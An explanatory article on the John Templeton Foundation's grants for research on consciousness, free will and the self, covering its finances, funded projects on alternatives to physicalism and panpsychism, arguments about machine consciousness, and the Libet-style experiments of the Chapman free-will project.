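# The John Templeton Foundation's funding of research on consciousness and the mind

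## The foundation and the questions about the mind that it funds

The John Templeton Foundation is a private foundation in West Conshohocken, Pennsylvania. It gives grants for research, mostly at universities, on questions that lie between science, philosophy and religion. Examples on its website include whether we live in a multiverse, whether we have free will, and what love is. Some of the grants fund research on the mind, especially consciousness, meaning subjective experience. Philosophers and neuroscientists have used them to study how experience relates to the brain, whether people consciously control what they do, and what a self is. Some of the answers bear on whether a machine could be conscious.

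### The founder and the size of the foundation

John Templeton (1912–2008), an investor from Tennessee who made his fortune in international mutual funds, set up the foundation in 1987. According to the University of St Andrews' *John Templeton Foundation* page, which was put online by a research project the foundation funded, he wanted to pay for innovative research, including in neglected areas, and to publicise it so that other scholars and funders would take an interest. The foundation's spending on publicity includes $240,115 paid in 2022 to the publisher of the magazines *Aeon* and *Psyche*, and $132,335 paid in 2024 towards *Closer to Truth*, a television series of interviews with scientists and philosophers.

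American private foundations must file a public tax return each year. The John Templeton Foundation's latest available return, its *Form 990-PF* for 2024, reports assets of $3,599,488,250 and $134,360,998 in grants paid that year. Its *Form 990-PF* for 2022 reports assets of $2,941,369,919 and $161,284,392 in grants paid. The assets are mostly investments, so their value rises and falls with the markets.

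Grant spending is steadier because tax rules require a foundation to distribute a minimum amount each year, roughly five per cent of its investments. The minimum for 2024 was about $177 million. Grants and the cost of making them covered $155 million of this, and a surplus from 2022 covered another $14.6 million. The foundation had to distribute the remaining $7.6 million in 2025.

### From inquiry to award

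A grant normally begins with an Online Funding Inquiry, a short application that anyone in the world may submit. According to Arizona State University's notice to its researchers about the 2026 round, the inquiry outlines a project's significance, approach, team, timeline and budget. The project must fit at least one of six funding areas: biology; mathematics and physics; religion in its relation to science and society; the development of character and virtue; individual freedom and free markets; and work that brings ideas to the public.

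None of the six headings is philosophy or psychology, so a project on consciousness has to be submitted under one of them. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *Grant FAQ*, staff may move a proposal to another heading, and the foundation receives too many proposals to give each applicant specific feedback.

Staff review every inquiry and invite some applicants to send a full proposal. In 2026 inquiries were due on July 15, decisions followed in September and October, and full proposals were due on December 4. The foundation gives priority to first projects of up to three years, according to its *Vision Mission Impact* page. A team seeking a second grant generally needs a detailed plan for covering more than half of the new project's cost from other funders. The foundation therefore does more to start research than to support it over the long term. Carleton University's *John Templeton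 Foundation Core Funding Areas*, a guide to the 2016 rules, already lists a maximum of three years, or five in rare cases.

A university that wins a grant may pass part of it on to other researchers as smaller grants, called subawards. In 2024, for example, the foundation paid Georgia State University $1,213,125 for a project titled "Applied research on intellectual humility: a request for proposals". In a request for proposals, the grant holder publicly invites other researchers to submit ideas and selects among them.

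This arrangement can give one grant influence over a whole research area. If a philosopher wins $2 million and passes on $1.2 million of it in twelve subawards of $100,000, the foundation has made one decision, but twelve groups work on the question as that philosopher framed it in the call for proposals. The main cost of research in philosophy is people's time, and $100,000 may pay a young researcher for a year. Twelve such posts are a lot in a small specialism. The people who hold them meet at the project's workshops, cite one another and later apply for jobs as specialists in the subject. Researchers who think the question is badly framed have less reason to apply. But subawards also put some distance between the foundation and the results, because academics, not foundation staff, choose who gets the money.

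Subawards also make the foundation's influence harder to trace, because its tax return lists the institution that received the original grant but not the researchers who received subawards from it.

### The separate Templeton charities

Several charities carry Templeton's name, and people often confuse them. Applicants completing the John Templeton Foundation's *Online Funding Inquiry (OFI) Form* (2026) must state whether that foundation, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Templeton Religion Trust supplied half or more of their organisation's revenue in any of the last three years. Each of the three makes its own grants. The Religion Trust concentrates on religion. The World Charity Foundation funds a wider range of science and paid for the best-known experimental tests of theories of consciousness.

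A much smaller charity, Templeton Foundation Inc, shares the John Templeton Foundation's address. It had total assets of $7.97 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's database of charity tax filings. The John Templeton Foundation has partly funded it, awarding it $1,746,789 for running costs in 2019.

*The Adversarial Collaboration*, an online article by Le about the consciousness experiments, makes a typical mistake in stating that the John Templeton Foundation committed $20 million in 2019 to a programme called Accelerating Research on Consciousness. The programme belongs to the Templeton World Charity Foundation. Le also shortens the funder's name to "the Templeton Foundation", as many writers do, which is actually the name of the small charity, whose assets would not cover half of the programme.

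The subject of a grant doesn't reliably identify the funder either. The World Charity Foundation has run a programme on "diverse intelligences", meaning the mental abilities of humans, animals, machines and other systems, but the John Templeton Foundation paid Indiana University $655,473 in 2024 for "Developing a research community in diverse intelligences". To find out which charity funded a piece of research, a reader has to look for the full name in the acknowledgements or in a tax return.

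### How much of the money goes to research on the mind

Research on the mind is a small part of what the foundation funds. In 2022 it paid Chapman University in California $534,406 for a joint project of neuroscientists and philosophers on consciousness and free will. This was one year's payment on a larger grant, and made up about a third of one per cent of the grants the foundation paid that year.

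In 2024 no grant on the foundation's list had the word "consciousness" in its title. The table shows eight payments from that year whose titles concern cognition, intelligence or the brain.

| Recipient | Title of the grant (some shortened) | Paid in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rehabilitation Institute of Chicago | The cognitive neuroscience of religious cognition | $1,894,638 |
| University of Rochester | Do neurons communicate with light? | $850,000 |
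| Indiana University | Developing a research community in diverse intelligences | $655,473 |
| Penn State University | The emergence of collective intelligence among simple communicating units | $550,000 |
| Macquarie University | Cognition all the way up? | $328,550 |
| Macquarie University | Are we rational animals? | $171,513 |
| Leiden University | Mystical entropy | $120,596 |
| Georgetown University | Understanding how brains represent God | $92,445 |

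Together these grants come to about $4.7 million, or 3.5 per cent of the year's total. Excluding the projects on religion, signals between neurons and collective intelligence leaves only the three Indiana and Macquarie grants, which make up less than one per cent. The year's largest payment, $3,399,545 for fellowships in theoretical and experimental science at a French research centre, was nearly three times as large as those three grants combined.

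These shares are rough, partly because titles can be misleading. "Unifying mind & machine", a fellowship at Berkeley, is about using machine learning to find new theories in physics. Other grants are borderline cases, such as the $1,259,516 that the University of Minnesota received for work on agency and purpose in biology. Payments for a project can also be spread over several years. Macquarie's "Cognition all the way up?" was still due $315,094 after 2024, and Indiana's project was due $1,529,434.

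Total grant amounts are available for some earlier projects, most of them outside the United States. In a 2019 statement published by ProPublica, the foundation listed $227,280 for "The New Concept of Mind" at the University of Tübingen and $216,720 for "Conversations with Human Unconscious" at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies received $199,990, though this was for a Russian translation of the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. An academy in Liechtenstein received $1,296,397 for a project on free will and divine action.

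The Jerusalem grant is typical in size. Under the 2016 rules, a "small grant" could not exceed $217,400, and many awards in the statement fall within a thousand dollars of that limit. For comparison, the University of St Andrews received $8,036,405 in 2016 to test a proposed extension of the theory of evolution.

### Consciousness, the brain and machines

A few terms from the philosophy of mind recur in the work that these grants paid for.

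**Consciousness** is subjective experience. There is something it is like to taste coffee or have a toothache, and presumably nothing it is like to be a brick. Consciousness is different from intelligence. A chess program can beat any human player, but its skill does not settle whether it experiences anything.

The **mind-body problem** is the question of how mental states are related to the brain and the rest of the physical world. When someone burns a finger, nerves carry a signal to the brain, the brain sends signals to the muscles, and the hand pulls back. The person also feels pain, and the problem is to explain how that pain is related to the signals and the movement.

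**Physicalism** is the view that everything, minds included, is physical or wholly determined by the physical. On this view, an exact physical copy of our world would contain the same experiences. Physiologists can explain a hand's movement by nerves and muscles alone, but pain seems to make the hand move too. One argument for physicalism is that the simplest way to reconcile these is to suppose that the pain is itself something physical in the brain.

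A common argument against physicalism involves a hypothetical scientist who knows every physical fact about pain but has never felt any. When she first burns her finger, she seems to learn a new fact, namely what pain feels like. If so, some facts are not physical. Many physicalists reply that she has only come to know an old fact in a new way.

**Dualism** is the view that the mental is something over and above the physical. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes held that the mind was a separate thing from the body. Many present-day dualists hold that there is only the brain, but that it has both physical and experiential properties, and that neither kind reduces to the other. Dualists can easily accept the lesson of the scientist's burn, but they have trouble explaining how experience causes behavior. If the nerves already account for the movement of the hand, it is unclear what the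 pain contributes.

**Functionalism** is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever material plays that role. A mousetrap is defined by its job of catching mice, and can be made of wood, steel or plastic. Pain, likewise, is the state that injury typically causes, and that in turn causes distress and leads the sufferer to protect the injured part and avoid whatever did the damage. The view is attractive partly because it allows for pain in animals such as the octopus, whose nervous system is very unlike ours.

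Most functionalists are physicalists, but not all physicalists are functionalists. Some physicalists instead hold that pain simply is a certain kind of activity in nerve cells.

The difference matters for whether a computer could be conscious. Suppose engineers build a robot whose computer has a state with the whole causal role of human pain. Damage causes the state, which then interrupts whatever the robot is doing, makes it guard the damaged part, and changes its memories, its plans and what it tells people. A functionalist has to conclude that the robot is in pain, because functionalists think being in pain is just having a state with that role. So on their view a conscious computer is possible in principle. It does not follow that any existing computer is conscious. A simple damage sensor has only a small part of the role, and functionalists disagree about how closely a machine would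 have to match the detail of the human case.

Critics of functionalism doubt that playing the right role is enough for feeling. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a huge population of people, each using a radio to do the job of one nerve cell, so that together they reproduce the workings of a brain. The system would play all the right roles, yet many people find it hard to believe that it would feel anything.

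Rejecting functionalism does not show that the robot feels nothing. It only removes one reason for thinking that the robot does. What comes next depends on the view that replaces functionalism:

- Someone who thinks that experience requires living nerve cells will say that the robot feels nothing.
- A dualist may hold that laws of nature attach experience to anything organised like a brain, computer chips included, or may hold that they do not.
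- A panpsychist, who takes consciousness to be a fundamental feature of the physical world, may grant some very simple experience to the particles in the chips, and must then say whether these add up to a single subject that feels pain.

The answer also has moral consequences. A being has **moral status** if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself, whereas smashing a parked car wrongs the car's owner. Many philosophers think the capacity to suffer is enough for moral status. If they are right and the robot is in pain, damaging it for fun wrongs the robot, whoever owns it. Others tie moral status to reasoning or to having one's own goals, and on their view a machine might matter morally even if it felt nothing.

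## Grants for alternatives to physicalism

The foundation has paid several groups to develop alternatives to physicalism. Which alternative a philosopher accepts affects what she can say about machines.

### New Directions in the Study of the Mind

In October 2014, the University of Cambridge announced that the philosopher Tim Crane would lead a research project on the mind, with £1.25 million from the foundation (University of Cambridge 2014). The project, "New Directions in the Study of the Mind", ran from July 2015 to July 2017. In a booklet of the same name (University of Cambridge 2015), Crane's team wrote that physicalism had dominated the subject for about sixty years, and that philosophers had argued at length about whether it was true but had done much less to develop a detailed account of the mind without it. The team wanted such an account of consciousness and of intentionality,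 the capacity of mental states to be about things, as a memory of Paris is about Paris.

One of the booklet's three complaints about the existing debate is that the terms are unclear. Physicalists disagree about what counts as physical and how closely the mind must depend on it. Most accept that an exact physical copy of our world would contain the same minds, but this might show only that minds and matter always go together, not why they do.

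Another complaint is that a proof of physicalism would leave most of the work of explaining the mind still to be done. If someone proved that the physical facts determine all the mental ones, we would know that something physical determines a toothache, but not what that physical thing is or how the toothache fits into the rest of the sufferer's mental life.

The team also complained that physicalists' actual theories had not done well. In the 1980s, several philosophers tried to explain intentionality by saying, roughly, that a mental state represents whatever causes it. But a coiled rope in a dark shed can make someone think there is a snake. If thoughts are about their causes, this thought is about the rope, and it is hard to see how it could be mistaken. Physicalists have proposed several repairs, but the team judged progress slow. This slow progress is weak evidence against physicalism,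 since by the team's own account its rivals had barely been developed.

According to the booklet, one of the two ways to reject physicalism is to find a counterexample. The best-known candidate is the philosophical zombie, an exact physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. If zombies are possible, the physical facts do not determine the facts about experience, and physicalism is false.

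The other way is to withhold belief in physicalism. It is a claim about the whole of reality, including everything nobody has yet examined, and arguably we don't know enough to accept it. Someone who withholds belief can still study memory or perception and use everything psychologists and neuroscientists have found. They also have much less to prove than someone who defends the zombie argument. But withholding belief gives them no reason to think that a computer could or could not be conscious.

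Crane's team also distinguished two senses of "reduction" in philosophy. An **ontological reduction** identifies one thing with another, as when physicists identify the temperature of a gas with the average kinetic energy of its molecules. An **explanatory reduction** uses one theory to explain why another holds, as when physicists use the statistics of moving molecules to explain the laws of heat. A philosopher can accept one without the other, and Donald Davidson accepted only the ontological kind for the mind. The distinction is useful for thinking about machines, because an engineer might explain everything a robot does from its circuits without settling whether any state of those circuits is a pain.

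The team described the project as "exploratory rather than ideological" and said it would not explicitly reject physicalism. The project left its conclusions open but was less open in its approach. According to its home page, *New Directions in the Study of the Mind*, it funded philosophers and scientists who took "non-physicalist and non-reductionist approaches", so physicalists had little reason to apply.

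None of the booklet's research questions is about machines, but one of them, whether functionalists have to be physicalists, is relevant to whether machines could be conscious. If they don't, someone can give up physicalism and still hold that a robot with the right causal organisation feels pain. The team was also interested in a revival of Aristotle's metaphysics, in which living organisms and their capacities are basic. That approach might count against conscious computers, but only if experience is a capacity that only organisms can have. The booklet contains neither conclusion. The project's *What we do* page lists the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that studies AI, as a collaborator, but mentions no joint work on machines.

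### From a subaward to a theory of knowledge

One subaward of £163,448, about 13 per cent of the Cambridge grant, went to the University of London for a project that the neuroscientist Colin Blakemore led from October 2015 to November 2017.

Another grant went to Declan Smithies, a philosopher in Ohio, for work in 2016–17 on "The Epistemic Role of Consciousness", according to Ohio State University's *Smithies receives research award from Templeton* (2015). In his book *The epistemic role of consciousness*, Smithies (2019) argues that without consciousness nobody could have a justified belief about anything. A justified belief is one that a person has good reason to hold, unlike a lucky guess.

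Smithies explains the idea with zombies in *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, a post on The Brains Blog. He asks the reader to imagine waking up one morning as a zombie, then making breakfast and going to work as usual without anyone noticing a difference. Smithies accepts that the zombie has internal states that represent the kitchen, and that these explain why it doesn't walk into the table. But he thinks it has no justification for believing that the table is there, and that perception and belief are, by their nature, states that can justify other beliefs. He concludes that the zombie does not perceive the table or believe anything about it. It only has states that play a similar role, which he calls "z-liefs".

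Smithies supports this partly with evidence from blindsight, which Berger describes in *Consciousness and its place in epistemology*, a review of the book. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they cannot see objects in front of them, yet can tell them apart when asked to guess. The usual interpretation is that they perceive the objects unconsciously. They don't normally form beliefs about the objects, because they feel they are only guessing. If unconscious perception justified such beliefs, these people would be irrational not to form them. Smithies thinks they are perfectly rational, and concludes that unconscious perception does not justify anything.

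In a second argument, a demon deceives a person about everything, but her experiences are exactly like yours. She seems as reasonable as you are in believing that there is a table in front of her, although she is wrong. Smithies explains this by claiming that experience alone determines what a person has reason to believe.

The main objection is that a zombie has much more than a blindsight patient does. Seeing a table differs from imagining one because the table you see seems to be right there. In a review of *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness*, Howell points out that a zombie's brain also treats seeing and imagining differently, and uses visual information in all the ways our brains do. He asks why this could not justify the zombie's beliefs. Blindsight cases don't settle the question, because the patients lack both the experience and the normal use of the information. The case of the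 demon's victim doesn't help much either if her brain works just as yours does, because you and she then share more than experience.

If Smithies is right, a hospital program that has no experience but finds tumours in scans more accurately than any doctor would know nothing about tumours, and would not even believe that there was one in the scan. A doctor could still learn a lot from it, as she can from a thermometer. Smithies does not mention machines in his post, so this example applies his theory to a case he does not discuss there. The theory also leaves open which machines, if any, have experience.

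The theory could also matter for moral status, if moral status depends on reasoning rather than feeling. Smithies holds that a zombie never acts rationally in the light of its own reasons, even though we can explain its behavior. If Smithies is right, a machine that feels nothing may not reason in the way moral status would require, though it still might if Howell is right.

A project on alternatives to physicalism funded this work, but a physicalist could accept most of Smithies's view. He sets aside the question of how consciousness fits into the physical world. But he rejects attempts to analyse consciousness in terms of its causal role, because he finds it easy to conceive of a zombie whose states play that role without any experience.

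### Panpsychism and the conscious universe

From December 2022 to August 2025, the foundation funded a project on panpsychism and religion (grant 62683), which Philip Goff of Durham University ran with Andrei Buckareff of Marist College. Goff is probably the best-known living defender of panpsychism.

Goff and Moran explain in *Is Consciousness Everywhere?* that the case for panpsychism starts from a limit of physics. Physics describes what matter does, but not what it is in itself. It describes an electron's negative charge, for example, by how the electron attracts and repels other particles. Panpsychists suggest that the electron is in itself a very simple form of consciousness, and they hope to explain our own experience as built out of such simple forms. They would then not have to explain how experience arises from matter that has none.

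The difficulty for panpsychism is the **combination problem**. Even if every particle in a brain has very simple experiences, it is unclear why these would combine into one person's experience of a toothache. William James gave the example of twelve people who each think of one word of a sentence. However closely they stand together, nobody in the group thinks the whole sentence. Goff accepts that this is a serious challenge.

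Cosmopsychists hold that the universe as a whole is conscious and that our minds somehow derive from it. This view avoids the problem of how small minds combine into large ones, but it has to explain how a single mind could contain billions of others that cannot feel one another's pain.

The grant mainly funded work on this version of panpsychism. In its description of the project, the John Templeton Foundation asks whether a conscious universe could be regarded as divine. Pantheists identify God with the universe, and panentheists hold that the universe is within God. The hope was that such a God might explain why the laws of physics are suitable for life, without belonging to a supernatural realm or raising the question of why a perfect creator allows suffering.

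Even if everything is made of conscious particles, computers need not be conscious. In an interview for the John Templeton Foundation's podcast, Goff said that a panpsychist need not think your socks are conscious, only the tiniest things that make them up. The same is true of a laptop. To show that the laptop has experiences of its own, a panpsychist would have to solve the combination problem by finding a rule for when particles combine into a single mind. A cosmopsychist would need a rule for which parts of the universe have minds of their own. Panpsychism therefore allows for conscious computers but gives no particular reason to believe in them. Goff also said in the interview that if trees are conscious, they matter morally in their own right. He was talking only about trees, but the same reasoning would apply to a conscious machine.

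In *Panpsychism and AI Consciousness*, Arvan and Maley (2022) argue that if panpsychism is true, digital machines may be unable to have coherent experiences. Their argument relies on the difference between analog and digital representation. In a mercury thermometer, the column gets longer as the temperature rises, so a physical quantity varies with the thing it represents. A digital thermometer stores the temperature as a string of ones and zeros, and ignores small differences in the voltages that carry them. Arvan and Maley think that brains represent quantities in analog form. If simple experiences come with physical quantities, a brain could combine those experiences into something coherent, while a digital computer would discard the differences that matter. A later preprint, *Non-analogical panpsychism*, disputes both this use of the distinction and the definition of coherent experience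 behind it. The argument also depends on a particular link between physical quantities and experience, which many panpsychists could reject. Arvan and Maley's paper came out six months before the foundation's grant began, so the grant cannot have prompted it.

Goff has drawn a conclusion about AI himself, and by a different route. Goff (2023), in *ChatGPT can't think*, argues as follows:

1. Consciousness evolved, so it must have made a difference to how animals behave.
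2. If known physics and chemistry determined all behaviour, consciousness would make no difference.
3. So the conscious parts of the brain must behave in ways that known physics and chemistry cannot explain.
4. What ChatGPT does could in principle be predicted from known physics.
5. So ChatGPT is not conscious.

Goff and Buckareff list this article among the project's publications, so it clearly shows a funded author taking part in the debate about conscious AI. But its argument does not depend on panpsychism, and a panpsychist can reject it. If consciousness is what matter is in itself, it already makes a difference whenever matter does anything, and no new physics is needed. Physicalists can answer the second step in a similar way, by saying that if pain is a brain process, it makes whatever difference that process makes.

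The third step is also a bold prediction, as neuroscientists have not found any part of the brain that breaks the known laws of physics. It is in tension with Goff's *Reply to Jerry Coyne* (2019), a post on his blog Conscience and Consciousness, in which he said that no experiment could decide between materialism, dualism and panpsychism. An experiment could refute the 2023 argument, which is a point in its favour. If the argument succeeded, it would rule out consciousness in any machine whose behaviour known physics can predict, including every ordinary computer.

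The foundation has also funded the psychologist Max Velmans and the philosopher Yujin Nagasawa to work on **nonphysicalist monism**, the view that everything is of one basic, nonphysical kind. According to the University of Birmingham's summary, the project's aim is "to establish" this view as a rigorous hypothesis with empirical support. The summary does not mention machines, and the view by itself does not imply anything about whether they can be conscious. Even if brains and computer chips are made of the same basic stuff, a monist still has to explain why that stuff has experiences when arranged as a brain, and whether it does when arranged as a chip.

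### The charge of bias

Critics say the obvious common theme of these projects is deliberate. The biologist Jerry Coyne writes in *Scientific American on a philosophical grift* (Why Evolution Is True, 2023) that the foundation "loves stuff like panpsychism because it's anti-materialistic". He was responding to a report on a workshop that Goff and Buckareff held at Marist College with the grant.

Coyne's label is open to question, because the philosopher Galen Strawson, who taught Goff, regards panpsychism as a form of materialism, and Coyne himself says in the same post that a property inherent in matter would be physical. But the foundation is clearly interested in the religious side of the subject. According to its description of the grant, the work might lead to a worldview better suited to human flourishing than traditional theism or atheism.

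Coyne had put the charge more carefully in *Templeton “dialogue” about free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2014). He thought the foundation picks people who are already likely to say what it wants to hear, but said he did not suspect the philosopher Alfred Mele, who held large grants for work on free will, of distorting his results.

Grantees mostly answer a different charge, that the foundation interferes with their work. Several commented on *Thoughts on Templeton Foundation Funding?* (2010), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports. Mele said he had felt no pressure to act against his better judgement. Steven Gross, who had received money for a project on evolution and culture, reported no strings attached and no interference. One philosopher who had refereed proposals for Mele's project said nobody had told him to apply an ideological test. Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, replied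 that the foundation's ideology shows in what it chooses to fund, not in its instructions to referees.

The philosopher Ned Block and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau won a grant to test whether conscious perception depends on the front of the brain or on the sensory areas. Both theories were entirely physicalist, and Block said soon afterward that he could not see how either result would improve his chances of another grant. So the foundation does not fund only opponents of physicalism. A critic could reply that it funds such work to gain respectability. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held a similar view, and compared the foundation to an heiress who buys great paintings so that she can hang her boyfriend's work beside them.

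The foundation's closest thing to a reply to the charge of bias came in July 2023, when it closed its Philosophy and Theology department. Its spokesman, Benjamin Carson, who had been asked about the closure and not about bias, told Daily Nous that the foundation remained committed to projects from many philosophical perspectives and faith traditions (*Future of Templeton Philosophy Funding Uncertain*). The foundation has also publicised at least one result that it might not have wanted. The Immanent Frame's *Nathan Schneider in The Nation* (2010) notes that the foundation announced the findings of a major study in which praying for patients did not improve their health.

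There is good evidence that the foundation's money affects which topics people work on. Dennett told Daily Nous that when the foundation helped pay for Cambridge's celebration of Darwin in 2009, it required the organisers to include workshops on Darwin and religion. The scale of its funding also matters. The site's editor roughly estimated that the foundation gave philosophers $57 million in the five years to 2016, about eight times as much as the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency.

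It is much harder to show that the money changes conclusions. Goff was publicly defending panpsychism by 2019, three years before this grant, so the grant did not bring him to that view. He and Buckareff also did not simply supply arguments for religion. The theologian Joanna Leidenhag argues that the reasoning behind panpsychism leads to belief in God. Both men wrote critical responses to her book, and Leidenhag (2024) replied in *Minding Creation*. In March 2024 Goff twice gave a talk called "A conceivability argument for atheism". The project also staged a public debate in which the physicist Sean Carroll defended physicalism against Goff.

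The funding could still have a subtler influence. Konrad Talmont-Kaminski, a researcher who had decided not to seek the foundation's money, pointed out in the Leiter Reports discussion that people are often unaware of what influences them. If so, grantees' sincere reports that they felt no pressure are weak evidence that the money didn't influence them. He added that when people like him don't apply, it changes what gets studied.

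This last effect could shift the balance of opinion in a field without changing anyone's mind. If a funder creates ten research posts for critics of physicalism, there will be more papers against physicalism, even if all ten researchers already rejected it. A reader who counts the papers might think that the arguments against physicalism had become stronger.

Better evidence would come from comparing applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed them. If the two groups held similar views when they applied and the winners later moved towards the foundation's outlook, that would suggest the money had changed their conclusions. It would also help to know whether grantees who reach unwelcome results are less likely to get a second grant. The foundation and the universities that ran its calls for proposals hold the records for both comparisons.

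## Grants on conscious control of action and on the self

The foundation has also paid for laboratory experiments on the mind. Experimental results can disappoint a funder, and the foundation's own founder openly believed that people have free will.

### The free will project at Chapman University

In 2019 the neuroscientist Uri Maoz began "Consciousness and Free Will", a four-year project at Chapman University. The project received $7.04 million, according to the university's *Brain Institute Receives Over $7 Million for Research on Neurophilosophy*. The John Templeton Foundation gave $5.34 million, and the Fetzer Institute and the Fetzer Memorial Trust gave the other $1.7 million. Eight neuroscientists and nine philosophers took part.

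"Free will" is too vague a term to test in a laboratory, so the team had to say what they were looking for. In the grant description published by the John Templeton Foundation, they chose **conscious control**, which people have when their consciousness guides what they do. A driver who sets out for the store and finds herself halfway to the office has lost it for a while. The team then asked three questions:

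- Do people's intentions cause their decisions and behavior at all?
- What does consciousness contribute when they do?
- Does conscious control differ between deliberate and arbitrary decisions?

A **deliberate** decision, such as choosing a job, has reasons and consequences, while an **arbitrary** decision, such as choosing between two identical tins of soup, has neither. The distinction matters to philosophers because people can deserve praise or blame for deliberate choices but not for arbitrary ones. It is also easy to study experimentally, because researchers can ask participants to make the same movement every time and change only whether the choice matters.

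When the John Templeton Foundation announced the grant, it said that the team deliberately included scientists who doubted that conscious intentions have much effect, such as John-Dylan Haynes and Mark Hallett. Maoz and Liad Mudrik of Tel Aviv University were more confident that they do. John Churchill, who directed the foundation's philosophy and theology programmes, said that John Templeton had believed in free will but wanted to follow the evidence even if he had to revise his beliefs. A mixed team partly protects against bias, but only in the experiments that the sceptics help to design.

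### Libet's experiment

The project started from an experiment that Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published in 1983. Participants watched a dot circle a clock face about once every 2.5 seconds and moved a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain's electrical activity (EEG). Afterwards they said where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* describes the procedure in detail.

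Before a voluntary movement, the voltage at the top of the head slowly becomes more negative. This change is called the **readiness potential**. It is hard to see in a single recording, so researchers align many recordings to the moment of movement and average them. *Volition and the Brain* (Frith and Haggard, 2018) reports that Libet's team found the readiness potential began on average 635 milliseconds before the movement. Participants reported the urge to move only about 200 milliseconds before it.

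This seems to show that conscious decisions come too late:

1. The readiness potential marks the brain's decision to move.
2. It begins before the person is aware of deciding.
3. A cause cannot come after its effect.
4. So the conscious decision does not start the movement.

Libet himself did not give up on free will. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* notes that he thought people could still consciously veto a movement their brains had begun.

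One objection, which appears in *The performance of mind*, is that the participants had already made a conscious decision before any of this happened, when they listened to the instructions and agreed to move at some point. Only their awareness of exactly when they would move came late.

A more damaging objection is to the first step. In 2012 Aaron Schurger, who later joined the Chapman project, and two colleagues proposed that the readiness potential is mostly a product of random noise. On their account, activity in the brain's movement areas drifts up and down, and someone with no reason to move at any particular moment moves when the activity happens to cross a threshold. Averaging the recordings from before each movement then creates the appearance of a steady build-up. Suppose an analyst takes the week before each record high in a share price and averages those weeks day by day. The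 average will climb towards the record even if the price moves at random, because the analyst has left out the climbs that didn't end in a record.

If Schurger is right, the brain decides not at the start of the build-up but when the activity crosses the threshold, which happens much closer to the time that people report.

### The charity experiment

Schurger's account implies that the readiness potential should be absent when people have a reason for their choice, because the reason, rather than noise, then determines what they do. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues tested this with choices between charities.

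The researchers recruited 20 people from the California Institute of Technology and the surrounding town, all active in their communities. Each participant first rated 50 charities from 1 to 7. In the main experiment, participants saw 360 pairs of charities and pressed a key with the left or right hand for each pair. In half the trials, they chose which charity might receive $1,000. In the other half, each charity might receive $500 whichever key they pressed. The screen and the movements were nearly identical in both kinds of trial.

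The researchers excluded one participant for poor recordings and another for very slow responses. The table gives results for the other 18.

| | Choice with consequences | Arbitrary choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to respond | 2.33 seconds | 0.99 seconds |
| Choices that matched the earlier ratings | 91% | 52% |
| Participants with a significant build-up in the last second | 5 of 18 | 14 of 18 |

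The ratings predicted the arbitrary choices barely better than chance, so participants were mostly following instructions. A clear readiness potential came before arbitrary choices, but the average signal before choices with consequences did not differ significantly from zero.

To check whether the longer response times explained the difference in brain activity, the team compared each participant's faster consequential choices with their slower arbitrary ones. These took similar times, 1.63 and 1.40 seconds, and the difference remained. A later signal, which reflects preparation to move a particular hand, was the same for both kinds of choice.

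The evidence that the readiness potential was smaller is stronger than the evidence that it was absent. In the first analysis, the data for hard choices were about twice as likely if there was no potential as if there was one, and the data for easy choices were about equally likely either way. Because this result was inconclusive, the team repeated the test with a different baseline, and the data for hard and easy choices together were three times as likely if there was no potential. However, this baseline would shrink any potential that was already building up a second before the movement. A test of the signal's slope, which does not depend on the baseline, favoured absence by about eleven to one for hard choices and three to one for easy ones.

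Even a smaller potential is a problem for Libet's argument, because participants made the same movements in both conditions. If the readiness potential were simply the brain's decision to move, it should have been the same in both.

Maoz and colleagues considered whether participants were only reacting to the charities' names as cues, without really deciding. They replied that hard choices took longer than easy ones, 2.52 seconds against 2.13, which would be odd if participants were only reacting. This is good evidence that participants weighed the charities against each other, but they could have done so unconsciously. The researchers did not ask when participants became aware of their decisions, partly because watching a clock can change the readiness potential. They accept that the experiment gives no positive evidence that consciousness plays a larger part in deliberate decisions. They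 also expect that some other brain activity comes before such decisions, since otherwise they would have to come from outside the brain.

The choices were also less consequential than they sound, and may differ greatly from decisions such as choosing a career. A lottery picked one trial from each of a participant's 40 blocks, then one block, then one of the 20 participants. If every entry had an equal chance, a single key press had about a one in 7,200 chance of directing the $1,000.

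This experiment looks more like a pilot for the Chapman project than a product of it. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2017) first posted it online as *Neural precursors of deliberate and arbitrary decisions*, two years before the project began. In their acknowledgements they thank the foundation and the Fetzer Institute for a joint grant, which is probably the Chapman one. But they also thank Big Questions in Free Will, an earlier programme at Florida State University that the foundation funded, as well as the Bial Foundation and other funders. In its 2019 announcement, Chapman gave the same comparison, between raising a hand at random and raising it to donate to a charity, as an example of future work. None of the sceptics the foundation named was an author.

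### The project's later work

Some of the Chapman money went to building up a specialism through annual meetings, online seminars and a yearly competition for students and postdoctoral researchers. One award in 2022 was worth $25,000, according to a CV published by UC Santa Barbara (2025). The same CV lists two grants from Big Questions in Free Will in 2011, so at least one researcher received money from both programmes.

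Maoz and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, another of the project's leaders, edited a 2022 book. It contains thirty exchanges in which neuroscientists and philosophers answer one another's questions, according to Duke University's *Free Will*.

Maoz has also moved on to recordings from inside the brain. Maoz's *Tracking the emergence of intentions in the human motor cortex* describes a system that read activity in participants' motor cortex, an area that controls movement, while they competed. Participants had only a limited ability to steer this activity, even when doing so would have helped them, but the researchers could reliably detect the commitment to act.

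The first finding may have little bearing on conscious control as people ordinarily understand it. A pianist controls the melody without being able to control any particular muscle fibre, and a person may likewise control her hand without being able to control the nerve cells that move it. Detecting a commitment to act also does not show whether a conscious intention produced it.

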